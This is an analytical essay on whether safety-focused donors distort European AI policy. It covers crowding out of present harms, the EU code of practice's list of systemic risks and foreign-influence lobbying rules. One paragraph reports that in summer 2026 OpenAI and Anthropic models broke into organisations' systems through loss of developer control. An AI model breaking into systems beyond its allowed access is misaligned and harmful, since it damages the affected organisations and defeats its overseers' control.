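Companies can also put pressure on governments in ways that don't appear in lobbying budgets. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he later backed down. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code of practice, and pushed for a pause in applying the Act.

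## The charge that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Rights-based groups complain that safety-focused donors, whatever their lobbying budgets, draw attention to catastrophe and away from people whom AI already harms, for instance through discrimination or surveillance. Some add that AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because it protects them from regulation. The two claims need separate evidence, because sincere warnings could still distract from present harms, and a company could use the warnings cynically without distracting anybody.

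### Why attention might be scarce

Regulators have few investigators and ministers have little time, so work on one danger can displace work on another. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that effective altruism makes this worse because its way of comparing risks nearly always favours the largest one. The group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), attributes the problem to expected-value calculations that include future generations.

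Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator can afford only one more project. It could investigate recruitment software that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants, or pay for a safety test that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. If it counts a trillion possible future people, the test saves a million lives on average, which outweighs the harm to the applicants and almost any other present harm. Loi and colleagues object that a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also distrust the probabilities, which come from expert opinion rather than counts of past events.

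This is a serious objection to the calculation, but it is less clear that European regulators rely on that calculation. An official can worry about an AI-assisted cyberattack in the next five years without giving weight to the distant future. AlgorithmWatch also says it takes long-term risks seriously and rejects artificial general intelligence only as "the sole focus". Its dispute with the safety movement is therefore partly about how much attention each kind of risk should get, though the paper doesn't specify a fair division of staff or money.

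As evidence on resources, the paper reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure its web version takes from a 2023 LessWrong post. This large sum was diverted from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent it there. A donor motivated by extinction risk might have funded pandemic research instead.

Loi and colleagues have a better argument for people who already care most about extinction. Human rights violations can weaken democracies, and weak democracies may fail to cooperate when a catastrophe threatens, so people trying to prevent extinction would have reason to protect rights as well. Loi and colleagues concede that empirical research would be needed to show how far the safety movement neglects such risks.

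The AI Now Institute describes how the displacement could happen inside government. It argues that interest in existential risk brought officials closer to AI companies, whose expertise they needed, and that most of the resulting safety measures were voluntary. Britain's testing institute fits this description, since it depends on companies for access to their models. AI Now also points to a speech Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave in London during the Bletchley summit. Harris called existential threats profound but said AI was already causing harms that "to many people, also feel existential". The speech supports AI Now's view of the summit agenda, but it also shows that a senior politician who disagreed with the agenda could still say so publicly.

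Before the lobbying on general-purpose AI that followed ChatGPT, researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. A House of Lords committee also concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and the nearer dangers it listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It did not list discrimination, so playing down extinction risk does not necessarily lead a government to take up the concerns of rights-based groups.

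A common reply is that people can care about both catastrophic risk and present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives this reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The reply works against anyone who wants the subject dropped altogether, but it doesn't help an agency with one vacancy choose between a biosecurity specialist and a discrimination lawyer.

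### Is existential risk an industry strategy?

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes the stronger accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He starts with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead warn of a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only their companies can control what they have built.

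Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from 2023. That March, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril notes that official documents on AI from a few years earlier, including the Commission's from 2021, did not list societal collapse among the risks.

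The speech is good evidence that the idea had reached the top of the Commission, but weaker evidence that it helped companies escape regulation, because the trilogue ended three months later with binding duties for the most capable models. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act "a few months later". If he means the digital omnibus, that came more than two years after the speech. The omnibus's delay to the high-risk rules fits the critics' account, but doesn't show that fear of extinction caused it.

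The moratorium letter is also an awkward example of an industry plan, because FLI organised it and was pressing in Brussels for duties on developers, which Google and Microsoft opposed. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives secretly agreed on a strategy and thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and used it. That explanation is easier to believe, and it does not require the people who started the story to share the companies' aims.

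Companies' behaviour changed when a legislature tried to act on the warnings. California's SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers, for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute recounts that large parts of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, and the governor vetoed it. If a focus on catastrophe simply benefited AI companies, more of them should have welcomed a law confined to it. AI Now argues that supporting regulation was easy in 2023 and that companies stopped once the political mood changed. This makes their warnings look opportunistic, but it also puts the companies at odds with groups that want those warnings written into law.

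Some critics say that fear of extinction makes AI seem more powerful and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry. It concedes that executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

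Kayser-Bril also wrote that the executives relied more on popular images from The Terminator and The Matrix than on facts. That was easier to argue in April 2026 than after that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into organisations' systems. The break-ins were a present harm to those organisations, caused by the developers' loss of control over their models, so they make it harder to separate AI's real dangers from its speculative ones. They were still far less serious than extinction, and companies may still exaggerate that larger danger.

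### Experiments on public concern

Political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments involving a total of 10,800 participants. Each of the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

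Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the distraction argument.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
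| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | The same | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | The same | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
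| June 2024 | The same | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck. Only the first result falls below 0.05 after the adjustment. It suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had absorbed their message.

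The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely among those participants. But only the May experiment included Britons, so a difference between countries is possible, and nobody recruited participants in the EU.

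Rating scales also let people call every danger serious, without the trade-offs a budget would force. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding stories about extinction to someone's reading, not the effect of printing them in place of stories about bias, which is closer to what critics fear. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

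People worried about extinction have welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts it but objects to Hoes calling the existential threat "sci-fi doom". Her use of that phrase makes it unlikely that she set out to help the safety movement. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

Other research suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper, one of whose authors works at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, advises people who want catastrophic risks regulated. It recommends campaigning on everyday harms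 to build demand for measures against AI risks in general. A rights-based group might gain from such campaigns, but it could fairly ask whether its allies would stay once they had the rules they wanted.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues to which the public gives low priority, as it did to AI in their five-country survey. Studying public opinion may therefore be the wrong way to detect crowding out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. Alongside that result, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

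### Which risks count as systemic

The code of practice for general-purpose models is the clearest case of an institution ranking these dangers. Its drafters had to decide which systemic risks every provider of the most capable models must assess. They gave discrimination lower priority as they worked, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, and partly restored its priority in the final text.

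| Version | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First and second drafts | A systemic risk for providers to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list "for potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example providers must draw on when listing possible risks; they then judge whether it is systemic |

The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. To identify others, a provider lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, analyses them, and keeps those that qualify as systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

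If a model writes worse summaries of job applications from women, its provider has to consider discrimination, but could conclude that much weaker models have the same fault and do nothing more. The provider could not dismiss the risk of biological weapons in this way, even if it thought the danger remote. The manipulation category does cover some threats to rights, such as the use of targeted persuasion to undermine elections.

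Both sides of the dispute could quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It begins with risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which favours a short list of risks, but it also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, which favours a longer one. In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft of the AI code. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) said that making the assessment of risks to rights voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They argued that a model's capabilities help determine whether the strict duties apply, and that its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to rights.

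The drafters had replied to such criticism that other laws were better suited to protecting rights. The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) found gaps in those laws. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's high-risk rules may not apply to an ordinary chatbot, even if the model behind it is biased. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities, and the narrow definition should include it.

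### Who narrowed the list

Companies are the best-documented source of pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for discrimination to be moved. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Meyer that he also saw pressure from the United States, where the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules.

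Another explanation is that the drafters copied what companies already did. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, responds to the argument that the third draft made compliance easy by following safety frameworks many companies were using. Most of those frameworks concentrated on catastrophic dangers, and Meta's and Google's left out bias. This would be a subtler kind of crowding out, in which protection from discrimination could be missing from the rules because it was missing from their template, without anyone having argued against it.

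The drafters' views mattered too. Nine independent experts, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, led work on the safety chapter, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A critic can therefore point out that one of the people who held this narrow view came from a donor-funded institute. But the nine also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who responded warmly to the negotiators' letter and said the drafters would work on the text further. The narrow view is also based on the Act's wording, so a lawyer could reach it without being concerned about extinction.

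Some donor-funded groups objected to the shorter list. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the joint letter alongside CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. They asked the Commission to restore fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the main list. FLI did not sign, though that is little evidence of its position. The letter is direct evidence that The Future Society and Pour Demain used some of their limited access to defend protections against present harms.

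*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment of the final text by the human rights group WITNESS, calls the code a significant step for fundamental rights but criticises the closed-door process with industry. The code's value for those rights depends on enforcement. The nine experts have asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. If it agrees, a provider that ignores ordinary discrimination will be able to cite an official document. The Commission can still do some checks of its own, since one lot of its 2025 tender covers discrimination.

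## The charge of foreign influence

Rights-based groups object to the safety movement's priorities, regardless of where its money comes from. Other critics object to foreign influence, by which they may mean that the donors are foreign, that the ideas are foreign, or that the donors are accountable to no one. The last objection would also apply to European donors.

### Who has made the charge

The most explicit version of the charge comes from Britain. A month after the Bletchley summit, Orlowski (2023), in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, wrote in the online magazine Spiked that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Orlowski argued that effective altruism and similar subcultures would have stayed obscure without "huge influxes of cash" from Silicon Valley billionaires such as Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud that autumn.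 In Orlowski's account, the money "bought respectability" through bodies such as Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and politicians then absorbed the ideas from their advisers.

Orlowski cites a total of some $500 million from effective altruists but doesn't separate British spending from the rest. The article also contrasts the panic of 2023 with the National AI Strategy of 2021. Orlowski reads the strategy as the government's sensible judgment that AI was unlikely to cause such harm. But the strategy also promised to take the long-term risk seriously, so the concern had reached Whitehall before the advisers arrived in 2023.

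Bertuzzi's 2026 article on the AI Office was more concerned with the movement's ideas.

European founders and investors have also appealed to sovereignty, but against the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Its initiators included the chair of Airbus, a founding partner of a venture capital fund, and Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral. O later told an inquiry at the French National Assembly that Europe's lag in cloud computing handed much of its infrastructure to the Americans. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that members of the European Parliament had similar worries when they questioned Anthropic.

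These complaints are about dependence on American technology. It would be a mistake to count them as support for the charge against donors.

### Are the donors and their ideas foreign?

Coefficient Giving is American, but Tallinn and Buterin are not. Many of the people doing the work are European. FLI's Mark Brakel is Dutch, Max Tegmark comes from Sweden, and the AI Office hires only EU citizens. The 13 experts who drafted the code of practice included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Marietje Schaake, who is Dutch.

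Employing Europeans is a weak defence against the charge. Google also employs Europeans to lobby in Brussels, and nobody concludes that its lobbying is European. A better test is whether a group would have argued for something else if its money had come from elsewhere, but there is rarely enough public evidence to tell.

The claim that the ideas are foreign is harder to sustain, at least in Britain. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, the pledge from which effective altruism grew, in 2009 (Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). A report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), says the movement began in British academia before it won over Silicon Valley. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute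 at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The worry about losing control of AI is older. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to be controlled.

Orlowski could reply that American money made these ideas influential, whoever thought of them first. That is a reasonable argument, but it shifts the objection from where the ideas came from to how money spread them. Orlowski also takes a label for the movement, "TESCREAL", from the American philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who works in the United States, so if an American origin discredited an idea, it would discredit some of the criticism too.

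Elected Europeans also made the main decisions. National ministers and the European Parliament had to approve the AI Act, and Parliament did so in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Those votes make it hard to describe the law as imposed by foreigners. They are weaker evidence of support for any single clause, because members voted on the whole text and few are likely to have studied the rules on systemic risk. The democratic argument is weaker still for the code of practice, which appointed experts drafted, and for the testing thresholds that contractors are now helping officials to set.

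### What remains if the donors are only unaccountable

Americans make much the same complaint about the same donors. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that groups linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Washington. Open Philanthropy is itself American, so objections to that programme cannot rest on the donor's nationality.

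The political theorist Rob Reich sets out the general problem in *Just Giving* (2018). A foundation that makes bad decisions has no customers to lose and no voters to remove it, and its grantees have good reason not to criticise it. Tax relief makes this worse, in Reich's view, because the public gives up revenue to support choices that a rich person makes alone.

Reich nonetheless defends foundations on one ground, which he calls discovery. They can pay for slow, risky work that companies find unprofitable and that politicians avoid because the results will come after the next election. The public can then decide whether to adopt the results. Early research on AI risk fits this defence well, since donors paid for it years before most governments took an interest.

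This defence applies less well to lobbying. It depends on the public judging the results freely, and a donor who also pays for advocates, fellowships and briefings for officials is trying to influence that judgement. Still, somebody has to explain technical findings to legislators, and the companies will do it if nobody else does. The difference between explaining and pressuring is a matter of degree.

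Defenders can also point out that nobody elects lobbyists of any kind. A trade union or consumer association can claim to speak for its members, but FLI has no comparable membership, and neither do many of the rights-based groups. How concentrated the funding is matters more than membership. If a few people supply most of a field's money, their mistake can spread to research institutes, training programmes and lobby groups at once, whereas a mistake by one of twenty independent funders does limited damage.

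The foreign source of the money adds to this problem. A European parliament can change the tax treatment of a European foundation or require it to publish more information. It has much less power over a foundation in California, though it can set conditions for the European groups that take the foundation's money and lobby. American taxpayers fund the tax relief on an American gift, so Europeans are not subsidising it, but they also have no say over the subsidy.

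### What the law treats as foreign influence

The EU has no law in force on lobbying for foreign governments, but the Commission proposed one in December 2023. People or organisations that lobby in the EU for a non-EU government would have to register, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*. The public would see how much money they received each year, which country it came from, and what their main aims were. The Irish Times' *Why foreign governments are paying lobbyists to make their case in Brussels* (2026) reports that such lobbying is growing as more countries turn to consultants instead of diplomats.

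Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions. The Council agreed its own on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026), and the two must now negotiate.

The definition of lobbying in the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) includes attending meetings, writing position papers and preparing amendments, so FLI's activities in Brussels would meet it. But under Parliament's text a private body counts as a sponsor only if its actions can be attributed to a non-EU government, for instance because that government has decisive influence over it. Nothing suggests that the American government controls Coefficient Giving or FLI. The Council also kept the law's scope to lobbying for non-EU countries, according to The Brussels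 Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026).

A private American foundation would therefore fall outside the directive, but the Council's version lets governments go further by keeping or adding national measures, as long as these do not arbitrarily restrict particular organisations. That worries charities. In *Transparency without stigmatisation*, the Balkan Civil Society Development Network accepts that Parliament meant to exclude general foreign funding and normal civil society work, but warns that vague terms such as "third-country sponsor" could be misused when governments write the directive into national law. Civil Society Europe, a network of non-profits, titled its response to the committee vote *A Better Version of a Bad Law* (Power, 2025).

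A country that singled out private foreign donations would also face a legal obstacle. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Hungarian law breached the free movement of capital and the rights to privacy and freedom of association. The law made charities register and label themselves as foreign-supported once their donations from abroad passed a set amount.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme has been in force since July 2025. Its general tier applies when a "foreign power" directs someone to influence British politics, and failing to register can lead to two years in prison. The UK Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) defines a foreign power as a head of state, a government or one of its agencies, a local authority or a governing party. Even a state-owned company doesn't count. A "direction" is an instruction the recipient has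 to obey, formally or informally, and a grant with no conditions on its use is not one.

Coefficient Giving's general support would therefore fall outside the scheme for two separate reasons: the donor is not a foreign power, and the grant is not a direction. The UK Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) gives charities a similar example. A foreign ministry pays an overseas non-profit and tells it to seek a change in British policy, and the non-profit passes a tenth of the money to a British charity, which lobbies officials. The overseas non-profit must register, but the British charity need not, because its own funder is not a foreign power.

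In another, more surprising example, a charity asks a foreign health ministry for a grant and explains that it will use the money to lobby MPs. The ministry agrees to the charity's terms. The charity does not have to register, because the plan was its own.

The British government at first wanted a much wider scheme. The original bill also covered any company or other organisation established abroad, with a few exceptions, according to a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. Open Philanthropy, FLI and Google would all have been "foreign principals" under that definition. A gift from Tallinn personally might not have been covered, because the definition did not mention private individuals. Parliament passed the narrower version in 2023.

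The table applies the draft directive to lobbying in the EU and the general tier of the British scheme to lobbying in Britain.

| Case | Draft EU directive | British scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving gives a think tank general support | Not covered | Not covered |
| FLI lobbies with its own reserves | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google lobbies on its own behalf | Not covered | Not covered |
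| American diplomats openly lobby officials | Not covered | Not covered |
| The American government gives a charity money without conditions | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| The American government pays a consultancy to lobby for it | Covered | Covered |

The last case may become more important. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, has published *How should democratic Europe respond to Washington's new ideological funding push?* (2026). If European groups took American state money to lobby on Washington's behalf, the directive would apply to them.

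### The American government's letter on the code

A foreign government did try to change the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. In late April 2025, shortly before the code of practice was due, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the third draft. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) reports that the letter, which Politico obtained, repeated many objections American technology companies had already made. The mission wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation", a goal the Commission had recently adopted.

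American-funded groups were pressing in the other direction. FLI wanted the code to require outside testing, which the Act does not, so that requirement may have been one of the elements the mission disliked. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline and published the code in July with the testing requirement still in it. The letter may have softened other parts, but Haeck's account predates the final version and cannot show whether it did.

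American influence on the code was therefore divided. The American government and several American companies wanted lighter rules, while groups with American donors wanted stricter ones. Anyone who objected simply to Americans influencing European lawmaking would have had to object to both sides, and most urgently to the government, which, unlike a foundation, can threaten tariffs. Yet neither the directive nor a scheme like Britain's would have required the American mission to register, because governments may lobby each other openly through diplomats.

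### Do critics apply one standard?

Few critics compare the different funders. Orlowski's article attacks billionaire donors but doesn't mention what technology companies spend on lobbying. Spiked has also received American philanthropic money. The Charles Koch Foundation gave its American arm about $300,000 from 2016 onwards, mainly for debates on free speech. An objection to American donors as such would therefore apply to Spiked too, though that doesn't make Orlowski wrong about effective altruism.

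Corporate Europe Observatory, which concentrates on companies, found that American firms made up nearly half of those invited to the special workshops on the code. It is equally critical of European firms. It reports that Mistral had 22 employees and was little more than two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, recalled making a suggestion and seeing "the highest instance of the state" act on it a week later. No donor-funded group in Brussels has described access like that. Critics of privileged influence should object to such access, which a concern about foreign influence alone would not cover because both companies are French.

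Members of the European Parliament have raised the same concern about a European. In June 2026 Brando Benifei and 40 colleagues asked the Commission to publish the mandate, selection procedure and declaration of interests for its industrial AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Dane who chairs the German company Siemens (Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026)). They could make most of the same requests about a donor-funded expert of any nationality in a similar post.

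SOMO, a watchdog that studies multinational companies, offers another standard that could apply to everyone. Its *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that a think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but technology companies fund it because that analysis generally suits them. The funder influences the debate by choosing which sincere people have the money to take part. This describes both Coefficient Giving's support for researchers who worry about catastrophe and other foundations' support for rights-based groups.

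SOMO's criticism is harsher for companies because they expect to profit from the policies their grantees defend. Safety-focused donors usually have no such motive, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Strict rules could cost Anthropic money, or hurt its smaller rivals more. Donors with shares in AI companies should disclose those shares when they fund work on AI law, as SOMO would expect a company to do.

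### Europe and the Trump administration's attacks

In September 2026 effective altruism became a target in Washington. The Pentagon presented it as un-American, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the thinking behind it "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast the movement as the enemy. European critics, by contrast, had presented effective altruism as an American import.

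European publications have mostly responded by explaining the movement. The Croatian daily Jutarnji list translated an article from The Economist as *Ovaj pokret prva je velika ideja 21. stoljeća* ("This movement is the first big idea of the 21st century", 2026). A long introduction in the French journal Le Grand Continent, *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), calls effective altruism the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. In London, *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a critical article in Imperial College's student newspaper, starts from the Pentagon's posts and uses Torres and Gebru's label, as Orlowski had. This small, uneven sample is weak evidence of European public opinion.

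European governments do not appear to have adopted Washington's line. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the EU was calling for global rules on AI the week Trump dismissed fears of extinction. The attacks may make it easier for European groups to deny that they serve American interests, and could also make donors more cautious about publishing grants, which would leave outsiders with less evidence about where the money goes.
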